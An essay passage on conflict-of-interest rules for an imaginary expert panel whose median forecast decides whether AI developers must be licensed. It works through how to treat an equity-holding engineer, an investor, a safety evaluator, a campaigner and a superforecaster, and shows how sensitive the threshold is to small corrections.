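The criteria are stricter for everyone on the imaginary panel because they have to answer a question that triggers licensing and can't wait three years to see who was right.

| Panel member | What matters most | Suggested treatment | Where reasonable people would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer with equity | Large stake, uncertain direction, knowledge that few others have, perhaps some control over the result | Gives evidence but does not vote | Whether she could vote after selling her shares |
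| Chip investor | Large stake, mixed direction, knowledge that independent analysts could mostly supply | Excluded from the vote unless he sells; may submit evidence | Whether a small holding in a diversified fund should count |
| Safety evaluator | Likely to gain from licensing but dependent on labs for access; knowledge hard to replace | Votes, with a modest discount | Whether her employer should first promise not to bid for the testing work |
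| Pause campaigner | Paid post, obvious direction, no special access to models | Gives evidence and arguments but does not vote | Whether to let her vote alongside a committed opponent of licensing |
| Superforecaster | Very small stake, strong record on other subjects, knowledge from public sources | Votes and discloses any forecasting work for clients | How far to correct for superforecasters' past underestimates of AI |

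The campaigner is the hardest case. She may have reached her 60% by studying the evidence more carefully than anyone else on the panel. Barring her while admitting someone who quietly dislikes regulation would push the median down. But a vote would let her help bring in the rule her employer exists to promote. Seating an equally committed opponent alongside her is fairer than seating her without one, but it works only if the two sides are about equally far from the truth.

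These choices leave two voters, the evaluator at 30% and the superforecaster at 20%. Their median is exactly 25%, so developers would need a licence. If the panel subtracts even 0.3 from the evaluator's log-odds because of her career, her 30% becomes 24%, the median falls to 22% and developers no longer need a licence.

The government should therefore fill the empty seats before it counts votes, for example with public officials who have tested unreleased models and academics who own no AI shares. It could also replace the single threshold with requirements that grow gradually as the forecast rises, so that a small correction to the forecast changes the requirements only slightly.

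The rules could be much lighter if the government asked the same five people what AI would score on a public benchmark next spring, and nothing else depended on the answer. All five could then take part after disclosing their stakes. The engineer would have to be excluded only if she could influence the score or had already seen it in confidence.
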